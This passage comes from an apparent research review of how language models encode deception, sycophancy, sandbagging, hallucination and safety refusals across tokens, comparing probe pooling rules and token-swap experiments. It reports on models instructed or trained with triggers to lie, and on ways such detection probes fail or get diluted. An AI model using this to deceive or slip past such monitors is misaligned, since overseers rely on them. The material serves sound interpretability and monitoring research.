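Part of this result follows from the design. If two models nearly agree at most positions and the program uses the second model wherever they disagree, the text should resemble the second model's. The team proves a version of this for a program that swaps whenever the KL divergence exceeds ε: the total divergence between the mixed text and the second model's text is at most ε times the expected number of unswapped tokens. But with a threshold of 0.03 and 1,000 unswapped tokens, the bound is 30 nats, which is too loose to guarantee similar accuracy. The experiments suggest that the small shifts at unswapped positions didn't matter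 much, because SimpleRL kept all of its small shifts in the reverse test and still lost its gains.

In a control experiment, accuracy improved much more slowly when the team inserted DAPO's tokens at random positions, which supports the idea that the chosen positions matter. In other tests, the program stopped swapping after a fixed number of tokens and the main model generated the rest of the response alone. Accuracy changed gradually as this number rose, so the gains didn't depend on a single token. However, swapping always started at the beginning of the response, so these tests can't separate the effect of more swaps from the effect of later ones.

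Many of the swapped words would look interchangeable to a human reader. They affected accuracy by changing what the model wrote next, so a token can determine whether an answer is correct without itself looking like better reasoning.

Finding these tokens required running both models at every position. *Nudging* (2024), an earlier method for getting untrained models to follow instructions, instead inserts a trained model's tokens where the original model is uncertain. The paper found that the original and trained models disagreed more often at these positions. But DAPO also changed some predictions that the original model had made with high confidence, so uncertainty alone would miss those changes.

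### Why early change can coexist with late learning

Deng and colleagues tested whether training works better with extra weight on early or late tokens. They increased the size of the advantage near either the start or the end of the response, which strengthened both rewards for correct solutions and penalties for incorrect ones. Extra weight on late tokens gave higher accuracy than extra weight on early tokens or no extra weight. This seems to conflict with the early peak in divergence and with their finding that replacing early tokens affects accuracy most.

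Divergence measures how far the finished model has moved from the original at each position, while the weighting experiment tests where stronger updates help most during training. A model could settle its opening choices early in training and still have more to learn about finishing a solution. The final version of the method fits this explanation, since Deng and colleagues applied the extra weight only after step 200, when accuracy had largely leveled off. Entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, was high at both ends of a response, so late choices still had room to change. Replacing an early token can also redirect a whole solution, but this doesn't show that the model needs a stronger update there.

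Some of the benefit of giving late positions extra weight may come from longer reasoning, since responses averaged 1,146 tokens with that weighting and 904 with extra weight on early positions. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.2% to 45.5% for one model and from 51.6% to 53.7% for another, but each model got worse on at least one benchmark.

The Qwen team's training experiment gives another reason not to assume that larger changes are more useful. Average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.1% when the team gave more weight to the tokens that were changing most, and to 44.9% when it gave more weight to those changing least.

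### Safety training and the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training had changed the output probabilities of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B mostly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Starting responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model that had not been safety-trained.

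Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation. Once a response begins with a refusal, even the original model is likely to continue refusing, so later refusal tokens already have high probabilities and both supervised fine-tuning and DPO produce small gradients on them. Their theorem assumes these probabilities approach one. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but only to around 0.5, which is too low for the theorem's bound to restrict the gradient. The mechanism is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish how strong it is in real models.

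Later training methods moved the changes deeper into the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ordered preference pairs from easy to hard and trained in three stages, updating the reference model between them. They report that this extended the effects of safety training beyond the first few tokens. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding whether to answer. The divergence between its trained and untrained versions spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, found high divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and low divergence on general prompts.

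The early peak that Qi and colleagues found thus depends on where the decision occurs in the text that the model learns to write. A refusal usually comes in the first words of a response, but a lie can come at any point, so judging whole responses does not inevitably produce an early peak.

### Token probabilities when a model states falsehoods

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) studied honesty by comparing the same model's token probabilities under different instructions. The team tested Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash on three sets of questions. The system prompt asked for either a normal answer or a false one. When it asked for a false answer, it told the model to state it plainly, make it seem honest or present it with maximum certainty. For each response, the team averaged the probabilities of the sampled tokens and the entropy at each position. Because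 the responses differed, a change in these averages could reflect different wording as well as dishonesty.

The table below shows the changes on ThoughtCrime, a set of 100 ethical scenarios with two options each. The ranges cover the three kinds of false answer.

| Model | Change in mean token probability | Change in mean entropy (nats) | Mean probability within the final answer, normal → false |
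|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +0.017 to +0.038 | −0.055 to −0.135 | 0.973 → 0.767 to 0.853 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.047 to −0.068 | +0.155 to +0.226 | 0.975 → 0.965 to 0.970 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | −0.016 to −0.029 | +0.042 to +0.083 | 0.942 → 0.940 to 0.946 |

GPT-OSS and GLM became less certain on average when they stated falsehoods, while Qwen became slightly more certain, so these averages contain no signature of lying common to all three models.

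However, token probabilities within Qwen's final answers fell considerably, even though the average for the whole response rose. That average didn't show the drop because it covered roughly 500 tokens, mostly outside the answer. The effect looks local, but the evidence is limited. The team could locate the answer in 94% of Qwen's normal responses but only 72% to 82% of its false ones, and the other two models showed almost no drop.

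Looking for the most extreme token didn't help either. In every combination of model, question set and instruction, the probability of the least likely token in a response averaged between 0.003 and 0.049, and the highest entropy averaged between 2.91 and 3.47 nats. A response of several hundred tokens almost always contains an unlikely token, whether or not it contains a lie.

The team also tested detection when the models were not told to say something false. A separate model read each response and its reasoning and judged whether it was deceptive. Low mean token probability detected deception with AUROCs of about 0.60 and 0.61 for Qwen on two question sets, and 0.52 and 0.74 for GLM. Asking these models how likely their answers were to be true worked better, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.88. For GPT-OSS on one set, token probability worked better than the model's own estimate (0.75 versus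 0.60), but that comparison included only about 30 deceptive responses.

Results for models trained to give false answers also vary. Asad and colleagues tested six models that answer falsely when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a female first name. In five of them, low token probability distinguished false answers from correct ones with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.98, but in the sixth the AUROC was 0.45. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested a classifier based on token probabilities across 31 open models. It detected instructed lies better in more capable models, but its performance dropped sharply on models trained to lie.

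### What output probabilities leave open

The swapping experiments measured mathematical accuracy, where a few choices can determine whether the final answer is right, but honesty may work differently. An equivalent test for honesty would swap tokens between an honest model and a version of it trained to deceive, then measure whether the finished responses mislead. It would also need to cover deception by omission or slant, which may depend on many small choices that a threshold would miss.

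Comparing two models shows only what training changed. If the original model already answers a question honestly, training may leave its probabilities unchanged, and the divergence will then be zero even at the words that make the answer honest.

If a model's output probabilities change at only a few tokens, the underlying representation could be local, persistent or distributed, because models with identical outputs can have different activations.

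*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted responses partway through, inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, and examined the activations at those tokens. These activations distinguished harmful text much better than activations at the last token the model had written, and they did so more clearly as the response grew longer. Activations can therefore contain information about harm late in a response even if safety training mainly changed the output probabilities at its start.

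Asad and colleagues looked for a similar signal of deception. They trained a probe on activations from Qwen and GPT-OSS at the point where each model judged whether a finished response was deceptive, and the probe reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. They then applied similar probes to activations recorded while the models wrote the responses, averaged over each response. These probes ranked the deceptive response above its honest counterpart in 66% to 69% of pairs, no better than some random directions. The average mostly reflected a few strong components, including one that tracked response length, so the test could easily have missed a signal present at only a few tokens.

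## Experiments that pool the same activations in different ways

Asad and colleagues averaged activations over each response, so a different pooling rule might have revealed a signal that their average missed. Comparing rules takes little extra compute, because a researcher can record a model's activations once and fit a probe under each rule using the same response-level labels. Rules that pick out a few tokens should work better for a local trait, and averaging should work better for a persistent one. The best rule has varied between behaviors and datasets, and how a dataset was constructed often explains which rule worked best.

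### How an attention probe learns which tokens to weigh

The mean, the maximum and the last token are fixed rules. An attention probe learns its own rule, using two vectors: a query θ_q and a value vector θ_v. In the version that McKenzie and colleagues use, the score for a text with activations a₁, …, a_S is

f = Σₛ wₛ (θ_v · aₛ), where wₛ = exp(θ_q · aₛ) / Σⱼ exp(θ_q · aⱼ).

The value vector scores each token for the trait, and the query determines each token's weight. The weights are positive and sum to one. Attention inside a transformer works similarly, but it computes a new query at every token, while the probe uses one learned query for all texts.

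In the earlier example, response A had nine tokens that scored 0.1 and one that scored 0.9, and response B had ten tokens that scored 0.2. Suppose these are value scores, and the query gives A's 0.9 token an attention score of 3 and every other token 0. The 0.9 token then gets 69% of the weight, A scores 0.65, and the probe ranks A as more dishonest, as maximum pooling would. If the 0.9 token's attention score is −3 instead, it gets less than 1% of the weight, A scores 0.10, and B ranks higher. An attention probe can therefore give different weights to an invented dosage and a harmless mention of the word "lie", as long as their activations differ along the query.

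The probe learns these weights from response-level labels alone. If vₛ is the value score θ_v · aₛ, the gradient of the response's score with respect to the query is

∂f/∂θ_q = Σₛ wₛ (vₛ − f) aₛ.

Training raises f for dishonest responses and lowers it for honest ones, so it adds weight to tokens that score above f in dishonest responses and to tokens that score below f in honest ones. An answer word that scores high in dishonest responses and low in honest ones gains weight in both. A word that always scores high gains weight in dishonest responses and loses it in honest ones, so the changes roughly cancel.

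The nonprofit research group EleutherAI starts training with the query at zero, so the probe begins by averaging the activations with equal weights. Its version also has several queries, called heads, and a learned bias toward early or late positions. If the bias toward late positions is strong enough, the probe becomes a last-token probe.

An attention probe can imitate both mean pooling and last-token pooling, but it may not match the better of the two. EleutherAI tested two small Gemma models on two collections of datasets. Mean probes generally beat last-token probes on the first collection and lost to them on the second. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes, but they weren't clearly better than last-token probes on the second collection. The training algorithm also affected how well the mean probes did, so a small gap between two pooling rules may only reflect how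 well each probe was trained.

The learned weights don't reliably show where a trait is represented. When EleutherAI added heads, the weights generally spread over more tokens, even though the activations were the same. A heavily weighted token may also carry information that attention brought from elsewhere in the text.

Some methods assume that only a few tokens matter. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) scores every token for signs of fabrication and trains on the *k* highest-scoring tokens in each response. This can work well if fabrications are brief, but the method can't test that assumption because it doesn't train on the other tokens.

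The order of scoring and pooling can matter too. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) distinguishes pooling the scores of individual tokens from scoring the pooled activations. With a linear probe, mean and attention pooling give the same score either way. Maximum pooling doesn't, because taking the largest value of each coordinate can produce a vector that matches no token. *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 pooling rules, including averages over named entities only and averages weighted by the model's own attention.

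### Judging the stakes of a conversation

McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules for detecting high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using synthetic messages from GPT-4o, and tested them on quite different material, including medical records and conversations about mental health. The attention, mean and softmax probes did best and differed little. The softmax probe weights tokens by the same score that it averages, so its result falls between the mean and the maximum. The last-token probe did consistently poorly. The maximum probe nearly matched the best three on one medical dataset, perhaps because specific words indicated high stakes there.

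The team suggests that averaging works because judging the stakes often requires context from every token. This explanation is incomplete, because the last token can attend to all that context. The poor result of the last-token probe shows only that the activation there didn't hold the information in a form the probe could read on new data. Averaging also reduces noise, so it would help even if every token carried the same information.

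Learned weights also caused some errors. In a message about a jammer, the word "jammer" had a high value score, but "research" and "purposes" had the highest weights, and the probe classified the message as low-stakes. Another probe score fell when a request for ways to harass people followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. Such dilution can be much worse in very long inputs. Stakes are a property of the situation a model is reading about, so these results may not apply to traits of the model's own responses.

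### Three behaviors in one model

Bajwa and Poesio tested five kinds of probe for high stakes, deception and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fitted probes in two ways, by taking the difference between average activations and by logistic regression, which learns a boundary between the two classes. They used each method with last-token and mean pooling, which gave four probes. The fifth was an attention probe based on logistic regression.

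The training data differed greatly between behaviors. For deception, the response was the same true statement whether the system prompt was honest or deceptive. For high stakes, each example was a user's message, and the wording differed throughout. For sycophancy, a professor stated a belief and the assistant answered in one short sentence. Sycophantic answers repeated a false belief and candid answers gave the truth, so the two usually differed only in their final word.

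The table shows AUROCs on new kinds of data. AI Liar contains 54 examples in which the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the system prompt. The role-playing set has 742 examples in which the honest and deceptive answers differ. The high-stakes set has 2,984 real conversations, and the sycophancy set has 1,000 exchanges about arithmetic.

| Probe | Deception: AI Liar | Deception: role-playing | High stakes | Sycophancy |
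|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

For high stakes, all three probes that used every token beat both last-token probes, which agrees with McKenzie and colleagues' result. For sycophancy, the last-token probes did better than the mean probes. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this to the template the replies share, because averaging over it dilutes the difference at the end of the reply. A simple calculation supports their explanation. If noise is independent across tokens, the mean over a 12-token reply beats a single relevant token only when at least four tokens carry the signal, and here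 usually only the answer word and whatever follows it can differ.

The attention probe did nearly as well as the best last-token probe, because it could learn to give more weight to tokens near the end. In one sycophantic reply, it put 0.38 of its weight on the answer word that echoed the user, compared with about 0.08 if all 12 tokens had been weighted equally.

The deception results show that the best pooling rule can depend on how the probe is fitted. On the role-playing set, averaging raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.554 to 0.706 but lowered that of the difference of means from 0.669 to 0.654. That drop is within the margin of error, but averaging clearly helped only one of the methods, even though both used the same activations. If it had helped because the trait was persistent, it should have helped both.

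The sycophancy probes may also have learned something simpler than sycophancy, such as agreement with the user. Every sycophantic reply agrees with the user, but so do candid replies to users who are right, which made up 29% of the candid training examples. A probe that detected only agreement would correctly order 71% of the pairs of sycophantic and candid replies and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of about 0.855. If the arithmetic set has the same mix, the best probe's 0.879 there is only slightly better than detecting agreement alone. On held-out examples like those in training, the best probes reached about 0.976, so they had learned more than agreement there. Bajwa and Poesio didn't test whether their probes could distinguish sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement.

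### Steering with the pooled directions

Bajwa and Poesio then used three of the five directions as steering vectors, the two from mean pooling and the one from the attention probe. They added these vectors at several neighboring layers and measured the effect in two ways.

The first measure was the model's judgment of a transcript. The model read an example without the behavior and answered whether the behavior was present. The researchers steered only the tokens of that transcript and recorded D, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The effect of steering was

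(D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without),

where D_steered comes from the steered transcripts, and D_without and D_with come from unsteered transcripts without and with the behavior. An effect of 1 means that steering moved the model's judgment as far as the actual presence of the behavior would.

The second measure was the model's own behavior. The researchers steered every token as the model wrote a response, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the response showed the behavior. Each condition had 24 responses.

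The difference-of-means vector strongly affected the model's judgment of real conversations. The effect was 1.34 at the largest strength, twice the average gap between the classes, but the rating of the model's own responses rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. In the role-playing scenarios, the effect on judgment was 0.35, and the deception rating was 6.71 with and without steering. The rating had less room to rise in that test because honest and deceptive examples shared the same prompts and the unsteered model already behaved quite deceptively.

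There were two exceptions. On high-stakes messages like those in training, the same kind of vector raised the behavior rating from 4.08 to 7.54. For sycophancy on arithmetic questions, a medium-strength vector raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42, but the model's judgment shifted in the opposite direction, with an effect of −0.92. The responses also became fairly incoherent, rated 4.17 out of 10 for coherence. Bajwa and Poesio didn't check the AI judge against human ratings, so garbled responses may have inflated some scores.

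At the largest positive strength, the attention probe's vector moved the model's judgment further toward the behavior on every dataset than the mean-pooled logistic regression vector did. For deception on examples like those in training, the effect was 0.56 for the attention probe's vector and 0.13 for the logistic regression vector. Weighting tokens may have produced a more useful direction, although the two probes also differed in how they were trained. Neither vector reliably changed the model's behavior, so a direction can reflect how a model evaluates deception in a text without controlling whether the model deceives.

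The researchers didn't steer with last-token vectors because steering would apply a direction measured at only one token to every token. Their best sycophancy detector was a last-token vector, so the experiment can't show whether the pooling rule that detects a behavior best also gives the best steering vector.

### Replacing the text of a response

The pooling method can even determine whether a change to the text raises or lowers a probe's AUROC. One experimenter trained probes on 287 role-playing responses and tested them on 912 responses from a dataset about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The activations came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which read the responses but hadn't written them. The experimenter then replaced each response with a fixed sentence stating the answer it had selected, and kept the original label.

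| Pooling | Original text | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Mean over the last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The AUROC was higher under full pooling, but the probe was not more useful. At 0.221, it usually scored honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones, so reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.779. At 0.428, reversing them would have given 0.572, only slightly better than chance. The fixed sentence therefore removed most of the difference that the probe had picked up.

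The experimenter fitted a separate probe for each pooling rule, so the comparison changes both the tokens and the direction that the probe measures. Besides changing the format, the replacement removed the reasoning that had justified the sandbagging label, made all the responses about equally short, and put the answer near the end. A sentence with the same answer but no reasoning may not be deceptive, even if it is still labeled deceptive.

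Other details limit how far the result generalizes. The confirmation test used a single model from the same family as one of the exploratory models. In Gemma-2-9B, the fixed sentence barely changed the AUROC under full pooling. The experimenter chose the four-token window using exploratory data but finalized it before the confirmation test. Predicting the labels only from which test each question came from would have given an AUROC of 0.946, and the probes may have used that information. After the experimenter corrected a formatting error in the training responses, the difference was still 0.395.

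### Averages, peaks and answer tokens

The role-playing and sandbagging data came from earlier work on larger models. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) averaged token scores over responses from Llama-3.3-70B and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. A summary on Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* page also describes failures, including a response whose mean score was wrong even though its individual token scores looked reasonable.

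Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, compared ways to aggregate the token scores from those probes: the average over the response, the highest token score and the average over the response's most important claim. They also appended a question about whether the response was deceptive and a one-word answer, then took the probe's score at that answer. One of their five datasets diluted deceptive claims with many honest ones, which should make deception harder to detect by averaging over the full response.

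Averaging over the full response was still among the best methods overall, with a mean AUROC of 0.94, while methods that read a single token did worse. Parrack and colleagues concluded that the probes detect deceptive responses well but deceptive statements poorly. This could mean that the signal is faint at many tokens and becomes clear only after averaging. It could also mean that the probes respond to the scenario's incentive to deceive, regardless of which sentence contains the lie.

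Research on factual errors had suggested that the signal is in single tokens. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) labeled whole answers as correct or incorrect and trained probes at different positions. They focused on "exact answer tokens", the tokens that would change an answer's correctness if altered, such as the tokens of "Hartford" in a sentence giving the capital of Connecticut.

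A probe at the last exact answer token of Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia questions, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response. On mathematics questions, the figures were 0.92 and 0.74. The advantage was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia, where the AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.81.

The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the answer and rose again near the end of the response. A probe at the end of the question, before Mistral had written anything, predicted with an AUROC of 0.76 whether the model's trivia answer would be correct. This early signal may reflect whether the model generally knows the answer.

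Two features of the experiment favor the answer tokens. These tokens determine the label by definition, because they are the words that make the response right or wrong. The researchers also used a language model to find them, which gave the probe help that a last-token probe didn't have. The main comparison covered probes at single tokens and left out a probe on the average activation. The results therefore show that probing the answer tokens works better than probing the end of the response, but they don't show whether it works better than pooling the whole response.

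### When the choice of tokens matters less

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied where the information at such tokens comes from. Across 12 models and four sets of questions, they stopped all later tokens from attending to the key words of each question. For some answers, this substantially changed a probe's estimate of whether the answer was true. For others, the estimate barely changed, even when the researchers deleted the question and gave the model only its answer.

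Luo and colleagues found the same division whether they probed the last token of the response, the last token of the exact answer or the token just before the exact answer. This shows that the source of the information can follow a similar pattern at different positions. The result doesn't contradict Orgad and colleagues, because Luo and colleagues don't report that probes at the three positions detect errors equally well.

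The experiment also makes a peak in probe performance weaker evidence of a local representation. When a probe's result at the answer token depends on the question, the activation there combines information from several places, so the probe may be detecting how the word fits the question.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) provides stronger evidence that token choice can be unimportant. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying four parts of the setup. One part was which tokens they averaged over: the first 5 of a response, the first 10, all but the last 5, all but the last 10, or only the tokens that the chat format adds around a message. The table shows how much of the variation in AUROC each of the four parts explained, along with results from a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B.

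| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts in the training responses | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

On a set of lies about known facts, a probe trained with generic honest and deceptive prompts had an AUROC of 0.374, while one trained with prompts about giving convenient but inaccurate answers under pressure reached 0.697. For this kind of probe, the type of deception contrasted with honesty seems to matter more than the choice of tokens to average.

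But all five options in the study averaged over some set of tokens, so it didn't compare the mean with the maximum, a single last token or learned weights. The training responses were also true statements with the same words under both prompts, so they contained no lie that a narrow window could include or miss. And the share of variation that a choice explains depends on which options the researchers include. Natarajan and colleagues' system prompts covered everything from white lies to forged evidence, so they varied much more than the token windows did.

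The small effect of token choice suggests that the difference between an honest and a deceptive instruction can be read from many parts of a response. The signal could be a persistent representation of an intention to deceive, or just a lasting trace of the instruction.

### How a dataset can decide the winner

In some datasets, the result of a pooling comparison follows almost entirely from the way attention works. Suppose two texts of L tokens are identical except for the last token. A transformer can't look ahead, so all the earlier activations are identical too. They cancel when a researcher subtracts one average from the other:

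mean⁺ − mean⁻ = (a_L⁺ − a_L⁻) / L.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this on 5,030 claims that ended in either "Yes" or "No". The difference between the mean activations pointed in almost the same direction as the difference at the last token (cosine similarity 0.99999) but was smaller by a factor equal to the text's length. Averaging adds no information about the label here, and it can make the label harder to detect by adding variation from the rest of the claim.

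Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data come close to this case. The text before the answer word is the same in both versions of a training reply, so no probe on those tokens could distinguish the two. This gave a token-by-token representation of sycophancy little chance to appear. The last-token probes could therefore have performed best even if a model represented sycophancy at every token of a longer, more natural reply.

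In the deception data, only the system prompt differs, so every token can carry information about it and averaging can help just by reducing noise. In the high-stakes data, the wording differs throughout, so a mean probe can also combine clues from many individual words. Its success there is compatible with each clue being represented locally.

The best pooling method may also depend on how difficult the task is. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in text. Last-token pooling worked best for environmental topics, and maximum pooling worked best for the other two. The paper suggests that environmental topics were easier to detect, so the last token may have held a good enough summary, while detecting the harder topics depended on a few strong signals. These are topics rather than behavioral traits, but the results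 show that the best pooling method can change even within one project.

Pooling can also recover information that no single position contains, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes. A gain from pooling doesn't prove that this happened, though, because a weak signal at every token could produce a similar gain.

A simple example shows what a strictly distributed signal could look like. Suppose a response has two tokens, each with an activation of +1 or −1. The signs match in dishonest responses and differ in honest ones, and both combinations within each class are equally likely. Neither token alone helps distinguish the classes. The mean is +1 or −1 for dishonest responses and 0 for honest ones, so a linear probe on the mean ranks the two classes no better than chance. The variance separates them perfectly, because it is 0 when the signs match and 1 when they differ.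 The forecasting paper uses a related method, covariance pooling, which measures how activations vary together across the text. An experiment that compares only means and last tokens could miss such a signal entirely.

A more informative experiment would vary the position of the decisive words. For sycophancy, some replies could answer first and then explain, while others could explain first and then answer. If the best window moved with the answer, that would support a local representation. If windows of equal size worked equally well everywhere after the answer, the model would seem to keep the information available, although the probe might still be detecting agreement rather than sycophancy. Researchers would need to test each probe both with its original direction and after refitting it for each window, to tell whether the signal had disappeared or only changed direction. Labels for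 individual tokens would also show whether high scores fall on the words that make a response sycophantic.

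## Experiments that label tokens or passages instead of whole responses

When a label covers a whole response, training has to identify the relevant tokens. Several researchers have instead labeled the words, sentences or passages where a behavior occurs and trained probes on those labels. These probes locate the behavior much better than probes trained on whole-response labels, but the reason is less clear. The model may represent the behavior at those tokens, or the probe may just have learned to activate at the labeled positions.

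### Marking the false words in short answers

The LessWrong post *try training token level probes* describes a small experiment of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For example, both answers about the capital of France opened with a true remark about the Seine, and the only difference was that one ended with "Paris" and the other with "London". Claude 3.5 Haiku then marked the false tokens in some of the incorrect answers. The experimenter discarded the answers where it had skipped tokens (about 10%) or marked nothing as false (about 30%), which left around 100.

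The experimenter trained four linear probes on activations from the middle of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. The first used the mean activation, and the second used the last token's activation. The third used every token's activation, with each token labeled according to its whole answer. The fourth used Haiku's labels, which were 1 for the false words and 0 for everything else.

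The third probe did badly because the two answers to a question are identical up to the first false word, so its training data included the same activations labeled once as true and once as false. The fourth probe fired mainly on the false words in new answers, although it missed some cities and sometimes fired on numbers or multi-token names. The mean probe did not help locate the false word, since its highest-scoring token was the same in both answers of a pair.

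The probe with token labels also beat the mean probe at judging whole statements, even though it was trained on 114 statements and the mean probe on over 600. But the two probes were tested on different statements, and those given to the probe with token labels may have been easier. The experimenter also used the test data to choose how strongly to regularize the probes. In a quick test on factual statements that weren't answers to questions, the probe with token labels transferred poorly.

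Qwen didn't write any of these answers, so its activations can't contain an intention to lie. It is reading another model's text, so it also can't know how a sentence will continue. In "the human heart has two chambers", the false word is "two", but the sentence could have continued with "atria" and been true. The activation at "two" therefore can't show whether the word is false. If Qwen had been writing the sentence, that activation might already have reflected what it was about to write.

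### Invented names and dates in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on the models' own long answers. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each entity and labeled it as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test with planted errors, this labeling procedure caught 729 of 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

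Even a label for one entity can be too coarse. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong. The team therefore combined a loss on every token with a loss on the highest-scoring token of each marked span:

loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ cᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ).

Here *p* is the probe's probability, *y* is the label, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The factor *c* is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from all tokens at first and only from the strongest token in each span by the end.

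The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. The last column is for a probe whose training also slightly adjusted the model's weights.

| Test data | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
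| Long medical answers | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On the long factual answers, the better probe found 72% of the invented entities when it wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. These figures cover only entities, so they don't measure how often the probe flags ordinary words. In the mathematics test, by contrast, each solution's score was the highest score of any token in it. The probes had not been trained on mathematics, so they seem to have learned something broader than whether a name is invented.

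Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones than probes trained on long answers. A probe attached to one model worked almost as well on text written by another, usually within 0.02 to 0.04. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect signs of factuality that different models share. This is a drawback for detecting dishonesty, because a probe that responds to a false statement the model is only reading can't be relying on the writer's state of mind.

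Some errors aren't located in any single token. The phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" contains a real institution and a real year, and is false only if the person wasn't elected then. In such cases Claude marked the whole phrase. Half of the marked spans in one test set had five tokens or fewer, but about a tenth had 13 or more.

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found that the signal can be very uneven even within a span. Measures of the model's uncertainty detected the first token of an invented passage with an AUROC near 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens was barely above 0.5. This may be because the rest of an invented name is easy to predict once the model has begun it. The result concerns output probabilities, and activations could behave differently. Prasad and colleagues' probe for false claims avoided the problem of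 uneven tokens because it scored each marked entity as a whole.

When the source of an answer is known, researchers can also control for the words themselves. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) did this in *CORTEX* for answers that were supposed to rely on retrieved documents. They ran a model on each answer twice, with and without the documents, and gave a detector the difference between the two activations at each token. Because the answer was the same both times, the difference reflects the documents' influence and not just the word itself. They trained the detector only on token labels and scored each whole answer by its highest-scoring token.

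They also smoothed the token scores, assuming that neighboring tokens usually share a label. To locate errors, they set the probability of a shared label at 0.993, which implies stretches of about 140 tokens with the same label. To judge whole answers from the same scores, they set it at 0.930, which implies stretches of about 14 tokens, presumably because heavier smoothing would flatten the brief peaks that a maximum depends on.

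### Sentences that lead a model to agree

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) labeled sentences in models' reasoning by their effect on the final answer. Four small reasoning models answered science questions in conversations where a user shared some personal stake or uncertainty and then suggested a wrong answer. The models could normally answer these questions correctly. For each sentence of a model's reasoning, Duszenko sampled 20 continuations from the text before the sentence and 20 from the text up to and including it. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered accuracy by at least 50 percentage points.

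In one conversation, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" as typical events at the edges of tectonic plates. The model favored the correct answer until it wrote a sentence about the tsunami. The log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the suggested answer's then fell from +5.4 to −2.4.

Linear probes on the last token of each sentence distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that had the opposite effect. Their balanced accuracy was 74% to 85%, where chance is 50%. Some of this accuracy may come from vocabulary, since the word "user" was ten times as common in the sycophantic anchors. The probes outperformed text-only classifiers only when the definition of an anchor required a large effect.

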